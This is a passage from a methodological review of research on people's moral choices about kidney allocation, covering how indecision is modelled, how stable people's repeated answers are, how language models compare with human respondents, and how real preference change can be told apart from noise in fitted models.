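For the second study, the researchers recruited two new groups. The attention checks were questions in which one of the patients had already died, and 132 people remained in each group after them. Each participant saw 40 random pairs of patients described by age, drinking and number of dependents. The researchers fitted every model to 20 of each person's answers and tested it on the other 20. They left out 26 people in the coin-flip group who never flipped the coin.

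The table shows how many people each model fitted best. It also shows, for the median participant, the geometric average of the probabilities that each model gave to held-out answers.

| Model | Best for, of 106 who could flip | Typical probability | Best for, of 132 forced | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too similar | 29 | 43% | 26 | 63% |
| Too different | 11 | 41% | 31 | 63% |
| Both undesirable | 8 | 41% | 1 | 57% |
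| Both desirable | 22 | 44% | 1 | 58% |
| Neither better on everything | 0 | 39% | 2 | 56% |
| Ordinary logistic model | 5 | 41% | 4 | 58% |
| Neural network | 30 | 32% | 61 | 61% |
| Random answers | 1 | 33% | 6 | 50% |

No single model fit everyone best, and McElfresh and colleagues conclude that different people are undecided for different reasons. That is plausible, but the table is weak evidence for it. The typical log-likelihoods of the "too similar" and "both desirable" models differ by 0.02 per answer, which over 20 answers makes one person's answers only about 1.5 times as likely under one model as under the other. Even if everyone flipped for the same reason, chance would make several models each fit at least one person best.

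The clearest result is that "neither better on everything" was not the best fit for any participant in the group that could flip. Most pairs in this survey involved a trade-off, and participants were usually willing to make one.

The "too different" model probably did well in the forced group for a technical reason. The researchers limited every weight to between −1 and 1. In the "too similar" and "too different" models, the number for choosing A is *s(A) − s(B)* and the number for choosing B is *s(B) − s(A)*, so the gap between them is twice the difference in scores. In a standard logistic model, the gap is just the difference. With the same limit on the weights, the first two models can therefore predict choices with much more confidence. Both reached 63%, while the logistic model and the two desirability models reached 57% or 58%, as we would expect if the limit were worsening the other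 models' performance (assuming that the researchers used the main text's formula for "both desirable"). So these results don't show that people who had to choose were privately torn between very different patients.

The neural network was the best model for 30 of the 106 people who could flip, but for the median participant it did worse than random answers. It had nearly memorised the 20 answers used to fit it, and its predictions were very confident even when wrong.

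Whichever model fitted best, participants generally favoured younger patients, lighter drinkers and patients with more dependents. A researcher who only wants to know whether a feature counts for or against a patient can probably ignore the reason for indecision.

### Conflict and indifference

A person can be undecided because there are strong reasons on both sides or hardly any on either. Flanigan and Si call the first state *conflict* and the second *indifference*. A weighted score can't distinguish them, because it adds up the reasons and keeps only the difference between the patients.

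Their model instead describes a person with several priorities, and it keeps the reasons for each patient separate. The model also covers principles about whole allocations, but in the simulations on indecision each priority concerns one feature. Each feature runs from 0 to 1, and the weights *w* add up to 1. The strength of the reasons for each patient is

*a = sum of w × (A's lead), over the features on which A is ahead*

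*b = sum of w × (B's lead), over the features on which B is ahead.*

Two thresholds, *t* and *k*, then determine the person's state:

- *Indifference*: *a + b* is below *t*, so there is too little reason to care.
- *Conflict*: *a + b* is at least *t*, but the difference between *a* and *b* is less than *k × (a + b)*.
- *Decision*: in all other cases, the person favours the patient with the stronger reasons.

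Suppose a person gives a weight of 0.5 to years gained, 0.3 to dependents and 0.2 to waiting time, and both thresholds are 0.25. In one pair, A is ahead by 0.6 on years gained and B is ahead by 0.9 on dependents, so *a* is 0.30 and *b* is 0.27. The reasons add up to 0.57, and A would need a lead of about 0.14 to win, so the person is in conflict. In another pair, the patients differ only in years gained, where A is ahead by 0.06. Here *a* is 0.03 and *b* is 0, and the person is indifferent. The scores differ by 0.03 in both pairs, so a Bradley–Terry model would predict the same near-even choice for both.

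If both thresholds are zero, indecision disappears and the model becomes an ordinary weighted score. Flanigan and Si prove that score-based models such as Bradley–Terry are exactly this special case if each priority is enough on its own to compare every pair.

To see whether real people show signs of indecision, the researchers coded transcripts of the 20 kidney interviews by Keswani and colleagues, both by hand and with a language model. The signs included hedging, changes of mind and discomfort about choosing. They found at least one sign in 18 interviews, and signs in two or more of the three choices in 8 interviews. Fewer than 18 people were probably torn, because the coding counted phrases like "I guess", which people also use when they have made up their minds. Other remarks are stronger evidence of indecision. One interviewee, weighing one patient's dependent against ten extra years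 of life for the other patient, said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

### What arbitrary answers cost

Flanigan and Si used simulated people to estimate how much damage forced answers can do. They drew 40 sets of true weights for five features, chose questions adaptively using the disagreement rule, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model. When the simulated people were undecided, they answered in one of three arbitrary ways. Flanigan and Si then had the fitted model choose among five candidates at a time and measured how much value its choices lost according to the simulated person's true weights.

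| How undecided people answered | Average loss | Worst possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Went by the most important priority that could settle the pair | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picked the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average loss is expressed as a share of the typical gap between the best and worst candidates, and the worst loss as a share of the largest possible gap. On average the fitted models made nearly the best choices, but in some cases they chose very badly.

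The weights were much less accurate. Their total error was between 14% and 24% of the largest possible error, compared with almost none when people answered as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. When people fell back on their most important priority, the model gave that priority an extra 0.13 of the total weight. When people favoured candidates like themselves, the weights were usually biased towards their own features.

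These models would have high held-out accuracy, at least if the test used typical cases that the person could decide. But in the third case, anyone who read the weights as the person's principles would mistake a bias towards similar people for a view about who deserves the kidney.

### What reported indecision is worth

In a second set of simulations, Flanigan and Si let people report that they were undecided. One program learned from these reports, and another threw them away. For comparison, a third program received forced answers from people who behaved exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. These are the results with both thresholds at 0.4:

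| Answers the program used | Average loss after 25 questions | Error in the weights after 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Choices and reports of indecision | 0.03% | 0.014 |
| Forced choices, ideal behaviour | 1.2% | 0.16 |
| Choices only, indecision thrown away | 1.8% | 0.34 |

The largest possible error in the weights is 2. The program that used the reports got the error below 0.05 after about 25 questions, while the errors of the other two were still well above that after 100. A survey can realistically ask a few dozen questions, but a hundred or more quickly becomes a burden.

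Reports of indecision are useful because they limit the weights from both sides. When a person picks A, we learn only that the reasons for A are probably stronger, but when they report conflict, we learn that the reasons for A and B are nearly balanced, which rules out weights that strongly favour either patient. Distinguishing conflict from indifference made almost no difference, so a survey that only needs the weights could offer a single "can't decide" button. The program learned almost as fast when it had to estimate the thresholds.

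Discarding reports of indecision was the worst option in these simulations, because the missing answers are not a random sample. Researchers still do this. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of language models' preferences, let the models answer "Equal" or "Depends" to moral dilemmas but excluded those answers from its preference rankings. It reported separately how often the models gave them.

The size of the savings depends on favourable assumptions. Flanigan and Si point out that real people may overuse the option to avoid the effort of deciding, and that the benefit may be smaller when the questions are random. The simulated people never misjudged whether they were indifferent, although their other answers were noisy, and they were undecided only for the two reasons in the model. If a real participant flipped a coin because a lottery seemed fair, the program would wrongly treat the reasons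 for the two patients as weak or nearly balanced. When the thresholds were so high that people were undecided most of the time, the ideal forced answers worked better.

Allowing people not to choose still seems sensible. The simulations probably exaggerate how many questions this saves, but participants in the coin-flip study used the option in 30% of their answers, and a survey that forced a choice would have recorded all of those as votes.

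### Language models rarely flip the coin

Some researchers use language models in place of survey participants, so it matters whether the models' answers show indecision in the same cases as people's do. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine models kidney allocation choices that people had already made. The models, which include GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

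On 14 pairs from the coin-flip study, the models mostly agreed with the human majority about age and drinking but were erratic about dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to favour the patient with fewer dependents. The models' answers also varied much less than people's. In forced choices, 17% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of answers from the eight models for which the researchers report this figure.

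On the eight patient profiles from the survey by Freedman and colleagues, every model agreed with people about which two patients ranked highest and which two ranked lowest. But many models gave more weight to drinking than to age, while the human participants did the opposite. The two DeepSeek models nearly always chose the younger patient, regardless of drinking or cancer history.

When the researchers added the coin flip, the models hardly used it. Even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which used it most, did so far less than people did. The wording wasn't the main problem, because the models still rarely declined to choose when the researchers replaced the coin flip with statements such as "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information".

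Dickerson and colleagues then fine-tuned four smaller open models, training them further on the first 30 answers from each of the 132 participants in each group of the second coin-flip study. They tested the models on each participant's last 10 answers. For comparison, they fitted two simple models to the same data.

| Model | Accuracy, forced choice | Accuracy, coin flip allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Language models before fine-tuning | 54–58% | 41–46% |
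| Language models after fine-tuning | 69–77% | 56–66% |
| Decision tree | 78% | 64% |
| Small neural network | 77% | 67% |

Fine-tuning made the language models much more accurate, but the best of them only matched the simple models. They also learned to flip the coin, but more than 60% of their flips were on questions where the human had chosen a patient, and they didn't flip on more than 75% of the questions where the human had.

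The researchers take this as a sign that the models can't learn the finer points of human preferences. Another reason is that the prompts described only the two patients, not the person answering. If one participant declines to choose when the patients differ slightly in age and another doesn't, no model could predict both answers from the patients alone. The result therefore shows that the models can't predict when a particular person will decline to choose, but they may still have learned when people in general do.

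In a separate test, the researchers put 20 of a participant's answers in the prompt and asked the model to predict the other 20. This barely helped: with forced choices, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 61% to 57%, and the largest improvement was Gemini 2.5 Pro's, from 58% to 64%. A decision tree fitted to the same 20 answers reached 77%, and a small neural network reached 82%. The answers evidently contained enough information to predict many of the participant's other choices, but these language models couldn't extract it from the prompt.

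## Testing whether people repeat their answers

A participant who has to choose between two patients but can't decide may choose differently the next time. Researchers can't detect this if they ask each question only once. Boerstler and colleagues note that most surveys for building moral AI include each question only once, although psychologists expect evidence that a questionnaire gives similar results on different days.

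Researchers check this by mixing a few fixed pairs of patients in with new ones and showing them again later, in the same session or days afterwards. The feature values stay the same, but the order of the features changes and the two patients may swap sides. These changes make a pair harder to recognise, so participants are less likely to answer from memory. They also expose habits unrelated to the patients. For example, someone who always clicks on the left-hand patient will choose each patient about half the time.

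*Response stability* is the share of a person's answers to one repeated pair that match that person's most frequent answer:

*response stability = times the person chose their more frequent patient / times they answered the pair*

A person who answers the same question ten times and chooses the same patient eight times has a response stability of 80%, whether that patient is A or B.

### What a coin-flipper would score

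The lowest possible score is 50%, but people who choose at random usually score higher, because the formula counts whichever patient happened to come out ahead. In ten coin flips, an even split has a chance of only 25%. A 6–4 split has a chance of 41% and a 7–3 split 23%. Averaging over all the possible splits gives a response stability of 62%. For any even number of askings *n*, the average is

*1/2 + C(n, n/2) / 2^(n+1),*

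where *C(n, n/2)* is the number of ways to pick half of the *n* askings.

| Times a person answers the pair | Average score of a coin-flipper | Chance that a coin-flipper scores 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 1 in 2 |
| 6 | 66% | 1 in 32 |
| 10 | 62% | 1 in 512 |
| 20 | 59% | about 1 in 500,000 |

The same effect raises the scores of people who lean only slightly towards one patient. A study that asks each question fewer times will therefore report higher stability for the same amount of wavering.

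A high response stability can also mislead, because two answers to the same question may differ more often than it suggests. Suppose a person with a response stability of 90% chooses A 90% of the time, independently at each asking. The chance that they pick A and then B is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, and the chance that they pick B and then A is the same, so their two answers differ 18% of the time. For a person who chooses A 80% of the time, the answers differ 32% of the time. This rate of disagreement is often more useful than the stability score, because most surveys ask each question once and we want to know whether a second asking would have produced the same answer.

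### Ten sessions in two weeks

Boerstler and colleagues invited online participants to ten sessions of 60 comparisons, on five days a week for two weeks. Six pairs came back in every session, once in the first study and twice in the second, so a participant who finished the second study saw each of them 20 times. The researchers designed three of the six pairs to be easy and three to divide people. These are the results of the second study, with the more popular patient described first:

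| Pair | Answers for the more popular patient | Average response stability |
|---|---|---|
| Three easy pairs | over 99% | 99.0% to 99.6% |
| Five more years gained and one more dependent, or two more years of waiting | 63% | 85.8% |
| One dependent and two more years of waiting, or ten more years gained | 53% | 86.4% |
| Four more years of waiting, or five more years gained and two dependents | 72% | 87.9% |

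The patients in the last three rows also differed in weight and in the hours they could work.

In the first study, only one of the three pairs meant to be controversial divided participants' answers, which split 59% to 41% with a response stability of 90%. On each of the other two, about 92% of answers favoured one patient, and stability was 94% to 95%. Across both studies, 10% to 14% of answers on the pairs that proved controversial went against the participant's usual choice. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10% to 18%, which is wider than the range in its tables.

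These averages combine people who differed widely in consistency. On each controversial pair in the second study, between 15 and 23 participants gave the same answer every time, while 8 or 9 scored below 70%. (These counts cover 55 people, although the main analysis has 52.) Someone who answered at random all 20 times would have about an 88% chance of scoring below 70%. So perhaps one participant in six was choosing more or less at random on a given controversial pair, while most of the others clearly favoured one patient.

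Only 5 of the 52 participants answered each of the six pairs the same way every time. This is a demanding standard over 120 answers, since someone who gave their usual answer 99% of the time would have only about a 30% chance of meeting it.

A sample can be split on a pair even if each participant answers it consistently. On the pair that divided answers 53% to 47%, two answers from different people disagreed about half the time. A rough calculation from the average stability and its spread suggests that two answers from the same person disagreed about 20% of the time. Most of the disagreement therefore came from people with different lasting views, and a smaller part came from people who wavered.

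### A larger study with more trade-offs

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025; published in the proceedings of an AI conference in 2026) reports a larger test. The researchers described patients by eight features, including the chance that the patient's body would reject the kidney, and invited people to five sessions of 60 comparisons each. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. The researchers analysed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions, so each person saw every repeated pair six to ten times.

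In two of the repeated pairs, nearly all the features favoured one patient. In two others, each patient was ahead on two features and the remaining four were equal. In the last two, the patients differed on all eight features, and each was ahead on about half.

On average, between 6% and 20% of answers went against the participant's usual choice, depending on the pair. The two pairs with the fewest trade-offs were the most stable. If participants had chosen at random, 34% of answers would have gone against their more frequent choice when a pair was shown six times, and 38% when it was shown ten times. By this measure, the 20% on the least stable pair was more than halfway to random choice.

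The scores in this study and in the second study by Boerstler and colleagues combine repeats from the same session with repeats from different days, so they don't show how often people changed their answers within a session, when they had little time to reconsider.

Many people dropped out of both projects. Boerstler and colleagues recruited 30 people for their first study and 82 for their second, but analysed only the 19 and 52 who had given at least half of the 600 answers. Keswani and colleagues started with 1,410 people. After the attention checks, 1,227 remained, and only 132 of these completed all five sessions. People who come back for several sessions of about 22 minutes each are probably more conscientious than those who leave. If so, the published figures overstate how stable an ordinary survey participant's answers are. Seeing the same pair up to 20 times may also have helped participants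 settle on an answer they would not have had when they first saw it.

### Haste and response time

If people changed their answers because they were hurrying, slower answers should be more stable. Boerstler and colleagues tested this in their second study by leaving out answers that took less than three, six or nine seconds. Average stability hardly changed, going from 93.1% for all answers to 92.1% for those that took at least nine seconds.

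On the three controversial pairs, answers that went against a participant's usual choice took 11 to 14 seconds on average, compared with 9 to 10 for the others. This comparison pools all the participants, so it could mean that people slow down when they waver or that people who waver are slower in general. Either explanation counts against haste as the main cause. But the link between average response time and stability was weak. Across participants and controversial pairs, the correlation was only −0.16 in the second study, and the first study found no significant correlation. Keswani and colleagues also found a modest association between longer times and lower stability.

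Haste may still matter for some people. Among the participants with unstable answers in the larger study, those whose fitted models also changed between sessions answered faster than those whose models stayed much the same.

### The number of features that differ

The evidence is mostly against the idea that comparing patients on many features at once overloads people's memory and causes mistakes. In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, the patients differed on five features in one of the easy pairs and in all three controversial pairs, but stability was 99% on the easy pair and 86% to 88% on the controversial ones.

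The larger study provides a better test because its researchers deliberately varied the trade-offs. In pairs where nearly every feature favoured one patient, the patients differed on all eight features. In pairs where two features favoured each patient, the patients differed on only four, yet participants' answers were less stable. Stability seems to depend on whether the features favour different patients, rather than on how many features a participant has to read.

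### How close the two scores are

The best-supported explanation is that people change their answers when, by their own standards, the two patients are nearly equal. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a weighted score to each participant's answers and calculated the difference between the two patients' scores in each repeated pair. On the controversial pairs, larger differences were associated with higher stability (correlation 0.43). Keswani and colleagues found the same association on all six of their repeated pairs.

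But closeness is estimated from a model fitted to the same person's answers, which can create a correlation in two ways.

One problem is that Boerstler and colleagues appear to have fitted the weights to all of a participant's answers, including the repeated ones. If the model were fitted only to the 20 answers to a single pair, the score difference would be 2.2 for a person who chose A 18 times and 0.4 for a person who chose A 12 times. Closeness would then depend only on how stable the answers were. The participant's other 580 answers weaken this effect but don't remove it.

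Keswani and colleagues avoided this by fitting the weights only to pairs they had not repeated. Their measure has a different problem. Fitted weights shrink as a person's answers get noisier, so every pair looks close for someone who answers erratically. Explaining that person's changed answers by the closeness of the pairs is therefore partly circular. Boerstler and colleagues' rescaling removes this problem. Keswani and colleagues' regression gives each person a separate baseline for stability, which should reduce it.

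Since each study largely avoids the problem that affects the other, closeness probably makes answers less stable. How much of the instability it explains is less clear. The participants didn't rate how difficult each choice was, so we also can't tell whether they struggled with the pairs that are close in the model.

Even a perfect measure of closeness would leave the underlying cause open. It would predict which answers will change, but not what changes them.

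Some people who changed their answers may still have had a stable view. Boerstler and colleagues point out that a person who is indifferent between two patients can choose a different one each time without changing their mind about either. Neither project offered a coin flip as an option, so these people had no way to report their indifference.

People repeat their answers less reliably on close pairs, but these pairs also show most precisely how a person trades one feature against another. Asking the same question several times and taking the majority answer helps. If someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time, the majority of three independent answers will match it about 95% of the time. For someone who gives it 70% of the time, the majority will match it only about 78% of the time. Three answers from one sitting may be less useful, since the same mood could affect all of them.

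### How many features a person uses

People who consider more features might be less stable, because they run into more conflicts. Keswani and colleagues tested this with the *entropy* of each participant's fitted model. They first estimated each feature's share *p* of the total influence on the model's predictions, and then calculated

*entropy = −sum of p × ln p.*

Entropy is 0 for someone who uses a single feature, 0.69 for someone who uses two equally, and 2.08 for someone who uses all eight equally. In the regression, response stability was about 12 percentage points lower for each additional unit of entropy. With closeness and response time held constant, it would therefore be about 16 points lower for someone who uses eight features equally than for someone who uses two equally.

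However, the direction of cause is doubtful. If a participant answers at random, the fitted weights will be small chance values spread over all eight features. By a rough calculation, the entropy will be about 1.8, the same as for someone who carefully balances six features. Unstable answers can therefore make a person appear to use many features even if they use none.

Participants who finished all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced their choices. According to the researchers, those with stable answers reported more features as relevant than their fitted models used. These participants may have overstated how many features they considered, or the models may have missed features that rarely changed their choices.

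### Repeated judgments of moral dilemmas

Answers to moral questions unrelated to kidneys are also unstable. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, six sacrificial dilemmas, in which causing one person's death would save five others. Participants used a seven-point scale to answer whether the agent should cause the death. They judged the same cases again 6 to 8 days later, with the characters' names changed to make the cases harder to recognise.

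Nearly half of the ratings (49%) changed when people were asked again. Of all ratings, 14% crossed the midpoint from "should" to "should not" or the reverse, and another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint. The 14% is comparable to the rough figure of 20% for a controversial kidney pair, since both are rates of disagreement between two answers to the same question, but not to the share of answers that went against a person's usual choice. The lower rate doesn't show that people are steadier about these dilemmas, because they could choose the midpoint when they were unsure.

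Closeness to the midpoint may not explain all of these reversals. A rating can cross the midpoint by moving only two points, but the average reversal was 3.6 points, more than half the length of the scale. Either many people weren't close to the middle, or they chose confident ratings for views they didn't hold firmly.

The researchers asked participants back for a third round to see how often they had changed their minds for a reason, and 241 people remained in the analysis. The odds of a reversal between the second and third rounds were about five times as high if the participant had reversed between the first and second, whereas a change based on reasons should usually last. Only 16% of participants said that thinking about a dilemma or discussing it had changed their mind, and they accounted for about 19% of the reversals. Scores on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking didn't predict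 who would change their answers.

The researchers acknowledge that these tests are imperfect, partly because people often misreport why they changed their minds. But the three results agree, and they make it unlikely that most changes over a week came from reflection. More than half of the participants reversed at least one judgment, usually only one or two, so the changes did not come from a few erratic people.

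### Repeat tests in health surveys

Health economists have run similar tests on choices between treatments or states of health. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Discrete Choice Experiment for Valuations of QLU-C10D Health States*, Gamper, Holzner and colleagues had about 300 people in Germany and 305 in France answer 16 questions, each a choice between states of health described by 11 features, and answer them again four to six weeks later. The Germans gave the same answer to 80.2% of the questions and the French to 70.6%.

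These researchers also report *kappa*, a measure that corrects for agreement by chance:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).*

If both options are equally popular, two random answers agree half the time. The observed agreement of 80.2% in the German sample then gives a kappa of 0.60, and the 70.6% in the French sample gives 0.41, almost exactly the published values. Gamper and colleagues conclude that the survey measures stable preferences rather than guesses. This is reasonable for the German sample, but the French participants' agreement was less than halfway between chance and perfect.

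Mørkbak and Olsen review earlier tests in *A within-sample investigation of test–retest reliability in choice experiment surveys*, including one by Skjoldborg and colleagues in which patients with rheumatoid arthritis answered three times over four months and repeated between 75% and 87% of their choices. At the low end, *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents* reports that 57.9% of answers to one repeated question were consistent. That question also let participants reject both options, which gave them more ways to change their answer.

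The table shows these results on the same scale. The figures for the kidney pairs are rough estimates based on the average stability scores and their spread.

| Repeated question | Time between askings | Same answer both times |
|---|---|---|
| Easy kidney pairs (Boerstler and colleagues, second study) | up to two weeks | 98–99% |
| Controversial kidney pairs (same study) | up to two weeks | 78–82% |
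| Sacrificial dilemmas (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong) | 6–8 days | 75% on the same side or still at the midpoint |
| States of health, Germany (Gamper and colleagues) | 4–6 weeks | 80% |
| States of health, France (same study) | 4–6 weeks | 71% |
| Arthritis patients (Skjoldborg and colleagues) | within four months | 75–87% |

When asked again, people seem to answer controversial kidney choices about as consistently as the other questions in the table. The comparison isn't exact, because the kidney researchers picked these pairs to divide people, while the health surveys asked about a mixture of easy and hard pairs. But the table gives no reason to think that moral choices about patients are unusually unstable.

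Mørkbak and Olsen had 25 people in Copenhagen choose between bags of apples, with one choice turning into a real purchase, and repeat the survey two weeks later. Participants were more likely to repeat a choice when the bags' fitted scores were further apart, and those who took longer over the second survey repeated fewer choices. Both patterns also appear in the kidney studies. The apple sample was tiny, but it suggests that the way people make choices in general could explain these patterns, without any appeal to morality.

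People seem to repeat fewer of their choices when more time passes before they are asked again. Among the surveys in Mørkbak and Olsen's review, participants repeated 64% of their choices after six months in one, about 60% after 11 months in another, and slightly more than half after a year in a third. These surveys covered different subjects, so time may not be the only reason for the decline.

In both the six-month and the one-year surveys, the weights fitted to the whole group did not differ significantly between the two rounds, even though individuals had changed many answers. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in a group. In *Stability of Stated Preferences*, Luyten and Kessels (2023) found that group weights stayed mostly the same when 612 Belgians set priorities between vaccination programmes in December 2019 and again in April 2020, during the first Covid-19 lockdown. The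 only clear change among these people was that the number of preventable deaths counted for less. Results like this are reassuring if the aim is to describe a population, but they don't show that a model of one person would still hold in a second survey.

Health researchers also use repeated questions to screen out careless respondents. *The Internal Validity of Discrete Choice Experiment Data*, which gathered test results from 55 data sets, found more failures on stability, the check that repeats a question, than on any other check. Jonker, Roudijk and Maas, in *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks*, conclude that repeated questions are an unreliable way to identify careless respondents. In nearly all their comparisons, a statistical test based on the likelihood of each respondent's answers did considerably better and needed no extra questions.

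Judging by the kidney results, researchers who repeated a controversial pair once and excluded everyone who changed their answer would lose about a fifth of their participants. Many of those excluded would have read both descriptions carefully and found the patients nearly equal. The remaining participants would be those with the clearest preferences, so the fitted models would make the public look more certain about who should get a kidney than it is.

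## Telling a change of principle from noise in the fit

Suppose a model fitted to a participant's answers on Monday gives a dependent the same weight as eight years of life, and a model fitted to her answers on Friday gives one the same weight as four. She may have come to care less about dependents. She may also have held the same view all week but answered a few close questions differently. Or her answers may have been perfectly consistent, but 60 were too few to determine the trade-off, so Friday's new questions led to different weights.

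Collecting more answers reduces the disagreement between two sessions' models that comes from noise or sparse data, but not the disagreement that comes from a real change. The person in an earlier example has fixed weights of 0.10 per life-year and 0.50 per dependent. By a rough calculation, two models of this person would disagree on about 7% of random pairs if each were fit to 60 answers, and on about 2% if each were fit to 600. Hardly anyone will answer 600 questions in a sitting, so researchers have to estimate how much two sessions' models would disagree if the person had not changed.

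### A rule-follower who never changes

Boerstler and colleagues ran the best control of this kind. For each real participant, they simulated someone who answered the same questions by a strict ranking of the features, never making a mistake or changing the rule. In the second study, this simulated participant gave the kidney to whoever had waited longer. If both patients had waited equally long, it chose by number of elderly dependents, then by years gained, lower obesity and working hours.

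The researchers fitted a separate model to each session's answers, whether real or simulated, and counted how often the models from two sessions chose the same patient across all possible pairs. They did this with random forests, which combine many decision trees, and with logistic regression. To compare people, they fitted one model to each participant's combined sessions.

| Models compared | First study, random forest | First study, logistic | Second study, random forest | Second study, logistic |
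|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rule-follower, different sessions | 88% | 90% | 89% | 89% |
| Same participant, different sessions | 81% | 85% | 80% | 83% |
| Different participants | 75% | 80% | 73% | 78% |

The rule-follower's models disagreed on 10% to 12% of pairs. Its answers had no noise and its rule never changed, so this disagreement must come from having only 60 answers per session and from any mismatch between the models and the rule. Real participants' models disagreed on 15% to 20% of pairs. Changes of mind can't be assumed to explain all of that disagreement, because the rule-follower control produced more than half as much without changing its rule.

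Real participants' models agreed about 5 to 9 percentage points less often than the rule-follower's. The rule-follower made no mistakes, whereas the repeated questions had shown that participants' answers were noisy. Response noise alone would lower agreement, so the gap measures noise together with any change in how participants decide. It therefore doesn't establish Boerstler and colleagues' conclusion that such a change occurred between sessions. The gap might also have been larger or smaller with another rule, such as balancing all five features, since the researchers tried only one rule per study.

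Participants varied widely around these averages. With logistic regression, the most stable participant's models agreed 90% of the time in each study, about as often as the average rule-follower's, so there is no sign that this person's view changed. The least stable participant's models agreed 72% of the time in the first study and 67% in the second, less often than two different people's models did on average.

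Models of different participants agreed only 5 or 6 percentage points less often than models of the same participant, a gap the researchers found surprisingly small. But the comparison between people used models fitted to up to 600 answers each, while the comparison within a person used models fitted to about 60, which contained much more error. A rough calculation suggests that the gap would be 9 or 10 points if all the models came from single sessions.

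### Adding the noise back

A better control would follow a fixed rule but make mistakes as often as the participant does. Researchers can find that rate by asking the same question twice in one session, when people have had little time to change their minds.

Psychologists who study choices between gambles call this approach the *true-and-error model*. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, assume that a person's true preferences stay the same within a block of questions but may differ between blocks. Any reversal within a block is then an error. Suppose that a person gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, and that the true preference differs between two sessions with probability *c*. The chance that two answers from different sessions disagree is

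*2e(1 − e) + c(1 − 2e)².*

In an invented example, if answers to a kidney question disagree 18% of the time within a session, the error rate *e* is 10%. If they disagree 26% of the time between sessions, the 'true preference differs in a fraction *c* of comparisons, where *c* is (0.26 − 0.18) / 0.64, or 12.5%. Most of the disagreement between sessions is therefore error.

The method assumes that true preferences don't change within a session. That assumption may be less safe for kidney choices than for gambles, because some interviewees changed their minds about a feature while explaining a single decision. *MARTER* (Birnbaum and Wan, 2020) models true preferences that drift gradually, and *Note on Birnbaum and Wan (2020)* tests the simpler method on simulated people, some of whom change preferences mid-session. Applying the method to one person also takes many answers. *Individual true and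 error model* (2020) notes that such experiments often need several sessions of an hour or more.

Participants in the second study by Boerstler and colleagues and in the larger study by Keswani and colleagues answered the repeated questions twice per session. The data would therefore allow this analysis, at least for groups of participants, but neither paper reports it.

Another control needs no repeated questions. A researcher could randomly split one participant's answers into as many groups as there were sessions, fit a model to each group, and check how often the models agree. The groups would contain the same noise and about the same number of answers as the real sessions, but any differences between days would be spread evenly across them. If the models fitted to the real sessions agreed less often than those fitted to the random groups, something must have differed between days, though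 it could be poor sleep rather than a new principle. Keswani and colleagues have made their data public, so anyone could try this.

### Model stability in the larger study

Keswani and colleagues measured *model stability* for the same 404 people whose repeated answers they analysed. For any two sessions of one person, they took these steps:

1. Fit a logistic model to the 60 answers from each session.
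2. Draw 10,000 random pairs of patients and let both models predict the choice.
3. Find *o*, the share of pairs on which the models agree.
4. Find *c*, the share on which they would agree by chance if each model chose at random but picked patient A as often as it actually does.
5. Calculate *model stability = (o − c) / (1 − c)*, which is the kappa formula from the health surveys.

With random pairs, each model picks patient A about half the time, so *c* is about 50% and the score is about *2o − 1*. On this scale, Boerstler and colleagues' logistic models would score about 0.8 for the rule-follower, 0.65 to 0.70 for the same participant, and 0.55 to 0.60 for different participants.

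The correction removes chance agreement but does not account for the small number of answers. Doing so would take a consistent-rule control, which Keswani and colleagues don't report. A control would have been especially useful in their study because they estimated eight weights from 60 answers, compared with five weights in the earlier study. If disagreement grows roughly with the square root of the number of weights, even a perfectly consistent person's models would agree only about 85% of the time, for a score of about 0.7.

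Models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less (correlation −0.12), which is the study's one sign of change that sparse data can't easily explain. If the models differed only because of noise, it shouldn't matter whether the sessions were two days apart or eight. But the effect is small, and it could also come from a single adjustment as people got used to the task after the first session, because the most widely spaced comparisons nearly always involve that session.

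The researchers also tracked how each feature's influence changed, using *Shapley values*, which divide a model's predictions into contributions from each feature. *Model shift* is the sum of the squared changes in these values from one session to the next. They measured the complexity of each session's model by its entropy, which is higher when influence is spread over more features.

Model shift can never decrease, because it is a sum of squared changes. Suppose a feature's influence is 0.6 in the first session, 0.4 in the second and 0.6 in the third. The shift is 0.04 after two sessions and 0.08 after three, although the influence has returned to its starting value. We would therefore expect a steadily rising shift from random error around fixed weights, as well as from a real change of view.

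### Four groups from two medians

Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median of response stability and again at the median of model stability, which produced four groups.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Session models | People | Complexity and how it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Low at first, then lower as the most important feature gained influence |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Higher at first, then lower as the most important feature gained influence and the second lost some |
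| Unstable | Stable | 55 | High throughout, with little change in the features used |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Highest throughout, with large changes in the influence of features |

The researchers describe these patterns as possible mechanisms of preference change. Complexity declined only modestly in the two groups with stable answers, where the correlations between entropy and session number were −0.23 and −0.19. Model shift rose strongly with each session in the group that was unstable on both measures (correlation 0.74), but it had to rise because it is a running total.

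A median split always puts about half of the people in the "unstable" half, even if everyone is very consistent, so the group sizes don't show how many participants changed their minds or that there are four kinds of people. The two stability measures had a correlation of 0.65. If both followed a bell curve, about 73% of people would fall on the same side of both medians, and 74% did. The groups look like four regions of a single cloud of points, and many people near a median could have landed on the other side by chance.

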